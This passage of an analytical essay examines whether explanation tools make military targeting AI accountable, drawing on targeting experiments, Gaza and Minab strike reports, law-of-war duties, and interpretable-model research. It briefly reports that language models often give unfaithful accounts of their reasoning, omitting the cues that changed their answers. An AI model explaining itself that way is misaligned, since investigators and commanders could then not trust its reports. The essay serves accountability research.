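Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. Their figure probably overstates the aversion. They say they compared only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but the comparison contains 516 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave advice (236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 rounds). Advice that was right half the time should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those rounds. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right the first time, saw the algorithm agree, and had nothing to switch to.

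The same problem would affect the rates of automation bias, since people who had already made the algorithm's mistake could not switch to it. Correcting this would raise both groups' rates, but probably the public's more, because they are likely to have made more mistakes on their own. The finding that cadets were harder to mislead should therefore still hold.

Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

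An experiment for the Australian Army tested a simpler aid, software called Athena AI that tracks objects on a screen and labels them with categories such as "building", "vehicle" or "person". *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants viewed simulated battlefield scenes, some with the software's tracking and labels, and said whether they would shoot. The labels made no significant difference to their choices, at least in uncomplicated scenes where participants were confident in what they could see.

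The labels in the Australian study are outputs rather than explanations, so the result bears only indirectly on heat maps or written reasons. It fits DARPA's finding about difficulty, because people who can already see a man with a rifle do not need software to point him out. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the alarm and some of the optimism about such software may be premature. Grainy drone images taken at dusk would be a harder test of either view.

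### "Black Box Warfare"

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) reports the experiments closest to this question. Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants considered proposed strikes, some of which would cause heavy collateral damage. The intelligence behind each proposal came from either the AI system or human analysts.

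Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler asked in their project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, whether personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because they worry about the technology's limits and about accountability. Many legal scholars expected deference. Shereshevsky (2026) reports the opposite in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, and the difference was greatest when collateral damage was high.

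Explanations seemed to change this. According to the abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups. Neither summary gives an effect size, so it is unclear whether the gap was large enough to change how a headquarters works.

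The "explainable" version may have shown participants evidence about the target rather than an account of how the model reached its recommendation. A reader of the full article, commenting under Schneier's post, describes the scenarios in the second experiment as having "three points of source data", which fits Shereshevsky's own phrase, "more detailed information".

For example, the screen might list a phone's location, an intercepted call and a drone sighting as evidence against a man. An officer can judge whether these items justify a strike, as they could if a human analyst had presented them. But the system might have selected the man mainly because he had changed phones twice that month, which is not on the list. The list would then be accurate evidence about him but would not faithfully explain why the model selected him. An experiment with such a display shows how personnel respond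 to supporting evidence, but it gives no reason to expect the same response to SHAP values or a heat map.

Evidence about the target may well be more useful to show. An officer who can check the sources can reject a bad recommendation without knowing anything about the model. The danger is that the system may leave information out. Another commenter on Schneier's post, who describes past work in a chain of human intelligence reporting, points out that a reader of such a display cannot tell whether any is missing.

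The study apparently measured whether participants approved the strike and how certain they felt. Approval is a measure of reliance, and certainty is a feeling about one's own decision, but neither shows whether the decision was correct. If the scenarios had no right answer, a rise in approvals after source data was added could mean that officers had overcome an unfounded distrust of good intelligence, or that three plausible details had led them to approve a bad strike.

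The same objection applies to Shereshevsky's statement that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. The experiments are good evidence that these participants did not prefer a machine's intelligence to a person's. But an officer can be suspicious of AI in general and still approve most of its mistakes. To show that participants also reject a machine's errors, the researchers would have to include recommendations they knew to be wrong and count how many the participants approved.

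The gap in approval rates can also close in more than one way. Suppose that, without source data, officers approve 60% of strikes based on human intelligence and 50% of those based on AI. The gap disappears if source data raises the AI figure to 60% or lowers the human intelligence figure to 50%. Both results would count as less algorithm aversion, but people living near the targets would face more strikes in the first case and fewer in the second.

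The commenter's description also suggests that only the second experiment included the source data. If so, the estimated effect of the data comes from comparing the two experiments. Differences in who took part, or when, could explain some of the change unless the researchers randomly assigned people to the two experiments.

Some of the variation in approval was unrelated to the display. The same commenter reports higher approval rates among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. An explanation that makes one officer hesitate may therefore have no effect on another, and a test with volunteers from one unit could give a misleading picture of the whole force.

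Shereshevsky presents the work as a single study with clear limitations. Unlike the civilian experiments, though, it had two thousand participants from the armed forces and used a realistic copy of a system in use. A follow-up could keep the copy and add recommendations that the researchers know to be wrong. Some participants would see the source data, others a faithful account of the model's calculation, and others a convincing but false one. If participants approved wrongly recommended strikes as often with the false account as with the faithful one, the explanation would be giving them confidence without helping them catch errors.

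### Quick approvals in Gaza

Press reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe officers who behaved very differently from the participants in "Black Box Warfare". That article, as quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post, mentions Lavender, a system that reportedly marked more than 37,000 people as targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Some operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. One intelligence officer, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier.

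The facts are in dispute. According to The Conversation, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and said its tools only help analysts gather and analyse intelligence. In a video cited in the same article, a senior official of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, talks about using machine learning to help identify Hamas targets. According to an article in the law journal JUSTICE, only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong.

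Even if the reports are accurate, they do not contradict the experiments. "Black Box Warfare" compared approval of intelligence from AI with approval of intelligence from humans, while the reports cover only how long officers spent on intelligence from AI. Suppose officers approve 95% of human analysts' targets and 85% of the machine's, spending 20 seconds on each. They are averse to the algorithm by the experiment's measure, yet they approve most of its targets with hardly any scrutiny.

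The circumstances also differed, since survey participants know that researchers will study their answers and have no superior waiting for the next target. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the short checks to automation bias, pressure for quantity and fatigue. Familiarity may also have contributed. Participants encountered the replica briefly, whereas an analyst who uses a system every day may stop looking for its mistakes, especially if it is usually right.

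Kahn and colleagues think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had decided to accept under Israel's rules of engagement, an explanation that does not depend on anyone's psychology. If a standing order requires staff to trust a score more than its accuracy warrants, an officer who signs quickly is following procedure. Training that officer to be more sceptical, or adding reasons to the screen, would not change the order.

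An officer could have a perfect explanation of why the software chose a man and still approve a strike that kills 15 civilians, if the limit on civilian deaths allows it. In an account carried by the NZ Herald, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military put the acceptable ratio in 2014 at one civilian for a high-level terrorist. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, says the ratio grew to about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war.

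Another Israeli system, Habsora, proposes targets and reportedly gives no reasons for them. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes this lack of reasons as unlikely to ease commanders' reluctance to rely on the system, which is consistent with the aversion found in the experiments. Reasons might make these commanders more willing to use it, but reading them would take time. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds a hundred targets a year with an AI system that could produce fifty a day. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve fifty in about 17 minutes, but spending ten minutes on the evidence for each would take more than eight hours.

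## What accountability requires of an explanation

An officer who approves fifty targets in a day may have to answer for one of them years later. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to give reasons for a decision, somebody else can test those reasons, and consequences follow if the reasons fail. The political scientist Mark Bovens proposed much the same definition in 2007. A soldier who tells a chaplain why he fired has not been held accountable, because nobody will test his reasons. Nor has an army that compensates a family without holding an inquiry, because it has given no reasons.

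Software cannot be held accountable, because nobody can demote, fine or imprison a program. An explanation tool can support accountability only by giving a person better reasons for a decision, or by giving reviewers a better way to test those reasons. How much it helps depends on what the person had a duty to do.

### Duties before an attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three main duties on people who plan or approve attacks. Distinction requires them to tell military targets from civilians and attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out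 to be civilian.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the fullest written version of these duties. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, though the three basic duties also bind them as customary law. The protocol requires attackers who are in doubt about whether a school is in military use to presume that it is not. The United States long disputed that presumption, but the Pentagon moved closer to it in a 2023 revision of its law-of-war manual, which instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

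The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway. He had honestly thought the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to him, although the Soviet advance he feared never came.

The date of an explanation therefore matters. If engineers produce a heat map for an inquiry six months after a strike, it may help show why the software made a mistake, but the commander cannot have relied on it. A written reason that appeared on the commander's screen is evidence of what the commander knew, even if it misrepresented the model. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could help excuse the commander who believed it, and the inquiry would then have to examine the people who bought, tested and approved the software.

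### Military policies and a civilian right

Armed forces have added policies on AI to these legal duties. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that it be "traceable". Its Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. NATO included "Explainability and Traceability" among the principles of its 2021 AI strategy, and the British Ministry of Defence issued a directive, JSP 936, in 2024. A US-led group of countries issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023.

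| Text | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "traceable" principle | Staff with an appropriate understanding of the technology; auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Department policy |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force; technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain | Department policy for weapon systems |
| NATO's principle | AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent | Political commitment |
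| JSP 936 | Systems and outputs that the relevant people appropriately understand | Ministry policy |
| Political Declaration | Auditable methods, data, design and documentation; users trained in the system's limits | Not legally binding |

Scott Sullivan points out in a Lieber Institute article that the declaration never mentions explainability or interpretability. It covers what goes into a model rather than the model itself. NATO revised its strategy in 2024 and kept its principles, but set no goals for explainability. The declaration's commitment to training partly addresses Sullivan's concern, since users who know a system's limits should be harder to mislead, but training cannot explain a particular decision.

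None of these texts requires a post-hoc explanation or sets a test of faithfulness. Because they use words such as "appropriate" and "relevant", each armed force can decide who has to understand what. A heat map or a two-day course might count towards that understanding. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to a real requirement, but it governs weapons, and it is doubtful whether it covers software that only proposes targets to a headquarters. A defence secretary can also replace a directive without a vote in Congress, so an investigator has to establish which version applied to the unit on the day of the attack.

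Civilians in the European Union have a firmer claim to an explanation. Under the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that providing a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither law gives the family of a person killed in an air strike a right to an explanation.

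### Sullivan's case for explanations

Sullivan argues that commanders cannot carry out their duties under humanitarian law without knowing the basis for a system's output. For the duty of distinction, he considers the hard case of a civilian who may be taking a direct part in the fighting. A US Navy handbook does not define direct participation and tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. Sullivan doubts that a commander can make that determination without knowing which facts led the system to its answer.

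Sullivan's argument shows that the commander needs facts about the person, but not necessarily an account of the model's calculation. As with the source data in "Black Box Warfare", a commander can weigh sightings and intercepted calls without knowing how the model weighed them. An account of the calculation may not supply those facts either. Suppose a man's score comes from a pattern in thousands of phone records, and a feature attribution shows that changing phones twice in a month added 0.31 to it. The commander has an explanation, perhaps a faithful one, but still does not know whether men who change phones are fighters. In such a case, Sullivan's argument is a good reason not to attack based on the score, even with an explanation.

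Proportionality has a similar difficulty. According to Sullivan, Canada requires commanders to have an "honest and reasonable expectation" of what an attack will contribute, and Germany holds that no abstract calculation of military advantage is possible. If Germany is right, the software's calculation would not be an acceptable substitute for the commander's judgement, even with an explanation. An explanation could still help with one part of the decision, the estimate of civilian harm. If the software estimates that four civilians will be in a building, the commander needs to know whether that figure applies at night or during school hours.

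Sullivan's case is strongest on precautions. He argues that it is hard to verify a target without knowing what information made it a target and how the system weighed that information. But verification means checking the target itself, for instance with a new image. An explanation helps if it tells the commander what to check. If a recommendation rests on a ten-year-old database entry, the most useful thing the screen could show is the entry's date, which requires no explanation algorithm.

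### Wood's case for trained teams

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explainability mainly serves engineers who design systems or look for faults in them. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on emissions from a radar or jammer. The soldier who launches it has to know when it will work and when it will not, but can use it responsibly without being able to explain its choices.

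More advanced weapons may operate without supervision, so nobody would be there to read an explanation during the mission. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition under which the weapon might encounter an object. It would either be too long to use or leave out something important.

When a person does supervise the system, Wood warns that a short explanation may omit the factor that caused the error. A full one may take a computer scientist's training to understand, and the supervisor may have only seconds to decide. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which an image classifier examined a picture of a dog. The heat map of evidence for "Siberian husky" was very similar to the one for "transverse flute". Wood also fears that armed forces will treat explainability as a formality, or assume that anyone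 with general training can operate any explainable system.

His alternative is human-machine teaming, in which a soldier trains with a particular system until they can predict its behavior, much as soldiers learn to work with animals in combat. The experiments with operators give this view some support, since explanations improved decisions only in certain conditions and took up the operators' attention.

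But this kind of familiarity takes time, and some systems change too quickly for it. The US Navy can now give its underwater drones a new recognition model in about six days, and a crew's feel for the old model may be wrong for the new one. Wood sets aside systems that keep learning during a mission, but frequent retraining between missions causes much the same problem.

Familiarity is also a weaker safeguard for decision-support software than for a missile. An analyst may know from experience that a program is right about 95 of every 100 targets. If it proposes 400, about 20 will be wrong, and that experience may not reveal which ones, even though the duty to take precautions applies to every target.

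Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false targets, even if this means missing some real ones. That assumption is reasonable in an argument about responsible use, but an inquiry cannot start from it, because part of its job is to find out whether the people involved acted that way. Wood does accept that explanations speed up the search for a fault after a system goes wrong, and an investigator will have some of the same questions as an engineer.

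### Unreliable human reasons

Demanding reasons from software may seem unfair if people cannot give reliable reasons either. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They explained that their mother used it or that they liked the box, and none mentioned the words. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographs, and the researcher sometimes secretly switched them. Participants noticed only a quarter of the switches, and the rest of the time they readily explained a choice they had not made.

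Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and a reserve officer in the US Army's legal corps, sees the same weakness on the battlefield. In 2015 US forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing about 40 civilians. Before the strike, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The man directing the crew from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. His answer assumed what the crew member was asking. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to reason in a circle like this, and that explainable AI could become easier to correct than people.

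The evidence about people is a fair warning against comparing AI with an ideal officer. Kovite's hope for machines, which was conditional on the success of DARPA's programme, has held up less well. Language models have since turned out to behave rather like the students, often leaving out the cue that changed their answer. They can also adopt an opinion from the prompt and then find reasons for it, much like the confirmation bias Kovite expected a well-designed algorithm to avoid.

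Investigators treat an officer's account as testimony, so they do not have to rely on the officer's introspection. They compare the account with radio recordings and other witnesses, question the officer again when it does not fit, and can recommend punishment for a lie. A program's explanation deserves the same suspicion. In one respect a program's decision is easier to test than an officer's, because an investigator who has the exact model and its inputs can change one fact and run it again, which is impossible with an officer.

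In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, propose doing without explanations for an AI's most creative advice. They compare the reasons an advanced AI might give to a parent's story about Santa Claus, comforting but unrelated to how the presents arrived. They would instead give the same problem to several independently developed AIs, pass on only the recommendations the AIs agree on, and call in people when the AIs differ. Artillery crews similarly fire only if separate calculations match.

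This protects against errors that the programs make separately, but not against errors they share. Suppose each of three programs independently has a probability $e$ of wrongly calling a site military, and a shared database is wrong about a fraction $s$ of sites, which misleads all three. The chance that they agree on the wrong answer is

$$P = s + (1-s)\,e^3$$

With $e = 0.1$ and no database errors, $P$ is 0.001. If the database is wrong about 2% of sites, $P$ rises to about 0.021, nearly all of it due to the database errors. Agreement would also give the commander too few reasons, because "three programs agreed" is evidence of reliability that an examiner can test but contains no fact about the target.

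### Explanations in a dispute

When engineers debug their own model, everybody involved wants the explanation to be right, but after a disputed strike the supplier, the intelligence agency and the commander may each want it to put the fault on somebody else. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests and the party being judged chooses the method and its settings. Many different explanations of one output are defensible, and there is usually no agreed standard for which one is correct.

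An invented target-ranking program shows how much freedom this gives. It scores each building as

$$\text{score} = 0.05 + 0.60\,L + 0.25\,V$$

where $L$ is 1 if an intelligence database lists the building as military, and $V$ is 1 if recent images show trucks outside. A building with both gets 0.90. The building turns out to be a clinic. The supplier and the agency that runs the database each produce a SHAP explanation, and each picks a baseline, the group of buildings with which to compare the clinic. In both groups, trucks stand outside 20% of the buildings.

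| Baseline | Average score | Credit to the database entry | Credit to the trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buildings in the town, 2% of them listed | 0.112 | 0.588 | 0.200 |
| Listed buildings only | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.200 |

The supplier presents the first row and blames the agency's database. The agency presents the second, in which the database entry contributed nothing and the trucks are the only reason. Both rows are correct, and each adds up to 0.90. The first explains why this building scored higher than others in the town, and the second explains why it scored higher than other listed buildings. A judge who saw only one row might not realise that the party presenting it had chosen which buildings to compare against.

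A party can also deliberately manipulate an explanation.

An examiner with full access to the model could detect a one-sided choice. But Bordt and colleagues point out that such an examiner hardly needs the explanation, because they can query the model directly. Here, setting $L$ to zero lowers the clinic's score to 0.30, regardless of the baseline.

The parties could answer much of the objection about choice by agreeing on the method, baseline and settings before any incident. The theorems on what an explanation can rule out would still apply, so a chart made by the agreed method might not show how the model would have scored a slightly different building.

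How reliable an explanation must be depends on the type of inquiry. After a serious accident, the US Air Force normally holds a safety investigation to prevent another, and can promise witnesses that it will not use their statements to punish them. A separate investigation gathers evidence for legal and public use. A heat map is suitable for the safety investigation, where engineers can treat it as a lead and test it. In the legal investigation, somebody's career or liberty may be at stake, and the defence is entitled to ask how often the method is wrong. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, US federal judges assessing expert evidence have considered whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is and whether other experts accept it. The suppliers of explanation software to armed forces have published no error rate for explanations on a fielded system.

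### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that put the number of children killed at at least 123. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Its sources said the US military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

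Most accounts of the Minab school strike begin with old intelligence. According to The New York Times (2026), when target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify them with imagery or data from another agency, which should have caught the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's report that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to make this check. These warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The Decoder adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

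AI's role is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials as saying that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from Palantir, to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign said that people were at fault, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon's review later named over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. The headline of Erfan's article overstates this as a finding that AI was to blame.

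These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Relying too much on software is a human failing, and the software may have processed a wrong record as designed.

By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had still not publicly accounted for the strike. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. Lawmakers demanded their release that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), which relays Bloomberg, says the report had been nearly finished for months when advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff it would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest.

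An investigator trying to assign responsibility would need roughly the following.

| What the investigator needs | Where to find it | Could an explanation tool supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who entered the site as military, and when anyone last checked it | Database history | No |
| What newer images and notes showed | Image archives, database notes | No |
| Who saw the warnings, and who decided to go on | System logs, messages, testimony | No |
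| Whether software proposed or ranked the site, and which version | System logs | No |
| Why the software ranked it as it did | The saved model and its inputs | Partly, as a lead to test |
| Whether a corrected record would have changed the result | A new run of the same version | Yes, if the tool can rerun the model with a changed input |
| Who approved the strike, what they knew and how long they took | Approval records, testimony | No |
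| Who cut the staff who might have caught the error | Orders and budgets | No |

Suppose Maven did rank the site, and a feature attribution showed the database entry as the main reason. The attribution could be faithful and the investigator could still learn little from it, because the fault would lie in the entry. It might also miss the most important fact. An attribution divides credit only among the model's inputs, so if the entry's age was not an input, the attribution could not show that the software had not used it.

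The main legal question does not depend on the model either. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. To judge that claim, an investigator has to know whether a fresh check was feasible and why nobody made one. If officers did dismiss the alerts, they already had a better warning than most explanation software could have given.

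Over-reliance on AI is harder to establish. Showing it would require evidence of what analysts used to check by hand, which of those checks they dropped, and who told them that the software made the checks unnecessary. A supplier's promises and a commander's demand for more targets per day could both be part of that evidence.

### The contract at White Sands

A dispute over a US Army contract raises similar questions, with far less at stake. The Army wanted a company to provide engineering and testing support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. TRAX International bid $420.0 million, but Southwest Range Services, which already held the work, won with a bid of $449.4 million. An evaluation board had listed each proposal's strengths and weaknesses, and the official who made the choice judged the winner's technical advantages worth the extra $29.4 million.

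The Army assigned one of the weaknesses on TRAX's list by mistake. It had marked the company down for planning to realign staff by mirroring the range's own organisation. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section and on a different subject, and the Army conceded the error. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests about federal contracts, still rejected the company's case in May. In *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), GAO found that the error had not harmed TRAX, because the official did not discuss the weakness when giving reasons for preferring its rival. The published decision does not mention AI.

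In late July TRAX sued in the US Court of Federal Claims. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports TRAX's allegation that the weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the board had checked. The Army declined to comment on the lawsuit. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports the Army's statement that the deciding official did not use AI to evaluate proposals. TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the board did.

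The mistake does not reveal who made it. Language models invent references, but a tired evaluator can also take a word from one part of a long proposal and attach it to another. To settle the matter, the court would need answers to these questions:

- **Did the board use AI, and for which tasks?** The answer has to come from the Army's records and witnesses. An explanation tool cannot supply it.
- **Who or what drafted each strength and weakness?** Prompts, drafts and editing histories could show this. Asking a language model afterwards why it found a weakness would not, since it could produce reasons for a finding that a person had written.
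- **Does the proposal support each finding?** Source-tracing software can help by locating the relevant passages, though a person with the proposal can do the same, as TRAX did.
- **Why did the tool produce the error, if it did?** An explanation tool could offer a lead by removing passages and running the model again, provided the Army had kept the model version, the prompt and the documents.
- **Did a person check the finding before it reached the deciding official?** Only records of the review and testimony can show this.
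- **Would the award have been different without it?** This is a question about a person's decision, so explaining a model cannot answer it.

GAO answered the last question from the official's written decision. The official described the weakness when comparing the bids but left it out of the reasons for choosing the winner, so GAO concluded that the official had not relied on it. The weakness may still have influenced the official, just as "ocean-moon" influenced the students who chose Tide without mentioning it. But a written decision gives a court something definite to test, and it commits the official to reasons that a losing bidder can challenge.

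TRAX argues that the official simply adopted the board's findings, so a tool could also have written the strengths credited to the winner. If that is true, removing one false weakness would not repair the evaluation. The published record supports part of the argument, since the official's comparison relied heavily on the strengths listed for each bidder, but it does not show that a machine wrote any of those strengths.

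No federal procurement rule specifically covers AI in bid evaluation, according to Federal News Network. Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted in its report, thinks agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. GAO did not settle the issue in an earlier protest by the contractor Salient CRGT because it treated the company's allegations about AI as abandoned.

Some military buyers now tell bidders in advance that AI may help evaluate their proposals. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a notice from US Special Operations Command that AI may summarise proposals and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks, but that government staff will make all final judgements. Bidders therefore know who will be responsible for the decision, but the notice doesn't address TRAX's complaint, which is about who wrote the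 findings that supported it. If its lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, the company may be able to obtain the Army's records of how the board used AI.

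## Other ways to make military AI answerable

An explanation tool could supply at most two of the eight things an investigator of the Minab strike would need. Armed forces can obtain some of the others by using a model that people can read, proving limits on what a model will do, measuring how often it is wrong, or keeping records and letting outsiders check them. Most of this work has to happen before anyone uses the system, which is a problem for a buyer who already owns a black box.

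### Models that people can read

A readable model that does the job as well as a black box needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018) argues this for courts and hospitals in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the user does not know which. Engineers looking for a fault then have to check both the black box and the model that explains it.

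The argument is a little too strong, because some explanations do not try to imitate the model. A statement such as "With normal vibration, this engine would score 0.20" is either true or false. But it describes the effect of only one change to one engine, whereas a readable model shows the effect of any change to any engine.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs. Because their model used race, they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS might not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

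The readable alternative can be as small as a scoring sheet. Doctors have used such sheets for decades. This invented one is for the mechanic's engine:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Vibration above the limit | +2 |
| More than 2,000 hours since overhaul | +1 |
| Metal particles in the oil | +1 |
| Oil temperature above the limit | +1 |
| Bearing replaced in the last 100 hours | −1 |

The total $s$ gives the risk of failure:

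$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2-s}}$$

An engine that meets the first three conditions has 4 points and a risk of 88%. If the mechanic fixes the vibration, it has 2 points and a risk of 50%. To get below the squadron's limit of 25%, she has to remove both remaining points, because even one point means a risk of 27%. A new bearing would remove one, and fixing the cause of the metal particles would remove the other. She can work this out in her head, without choosing a baseline.

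She can also see what the sheet leaves out. If a bird was sucked into the engine last week, she knows the score doesn't include that. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A readable ranking of targets would likewise have shown whether the age of a database entry counted.

Models with fewer inputs also reduce the chance of clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 inputs is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%, compared with about 5% for a form with five.

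A program can find such models from data by solving

$$\min_{f}\;\big(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}\big) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where $f$ is a candidate model and its size is the number of conditions. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a condition only if that cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, though Rudin and colleagues have written programs that finish within minutes on problems of moderate size. People who know engines also have to decide which conditions are worth trying. And a supplier may not want to sell a model that its customer could copy onto an index card.

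### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features, and describes DARPA's chart of it as fictional. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a project on New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed data set, and correcting the data after reading the models' results helped much more than changing the algorithm. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked for black boxes with explanations, interpretable models did as well as black boxes.

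These cases come largely from Rudin's own work, and none is military. They are also consistent with the sonar experiment in which a network with hidden units beat a simpler one by 17 points, because raw frequency bands are not meaningful features in Rudin's sense. The length of a shadow would be a meaningful feature, but the system that measures it in a murky image may well be a neural network.

Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that if many different models predict a data set about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This abundance of models makes SHAP rankings change when engineers retrain a model, but it also lets the buyer choose a version people can read. A particular data set may still have no simple model that is good enough.

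One of Rudin's proposals would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker one would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. An air force could put the weaker rule into its maintenance contracts at little cost. If the black box then caught forty more failures a year than a scoring sheet, commanders might reasonably prefer it, and they would know what they gained by accepting its opacity.

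Images are harder, because a short list of pixels means nothing. Rudin describes networks that learn prototypes, which are patches of training images typical of each class. To label a photograph of a bird, such a network compares parts of the image with stored patches of heads, throats and feathers, then adds up the weighted similarities. The network calculates its label directly from these comparisons, and such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers built them. Before the navy accepted a mine classifier, a tester could look through its prototypes and find one that showed only rippled sand. However, a deep network still computes the similarity, so an officer can see that two patches count as alike without knowing whether the network is comparing their shape, brightness or texture.

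Systems that process language are even harder to make answerable because, as Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, a decision tree can't replace a language model. Leonelli proposes that the language model read the documents and fill in the variables of a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that experts have drawn up in advance. The network, rather than the language model, would do the reasoning, and it would send inconsistent entries back for another reading.

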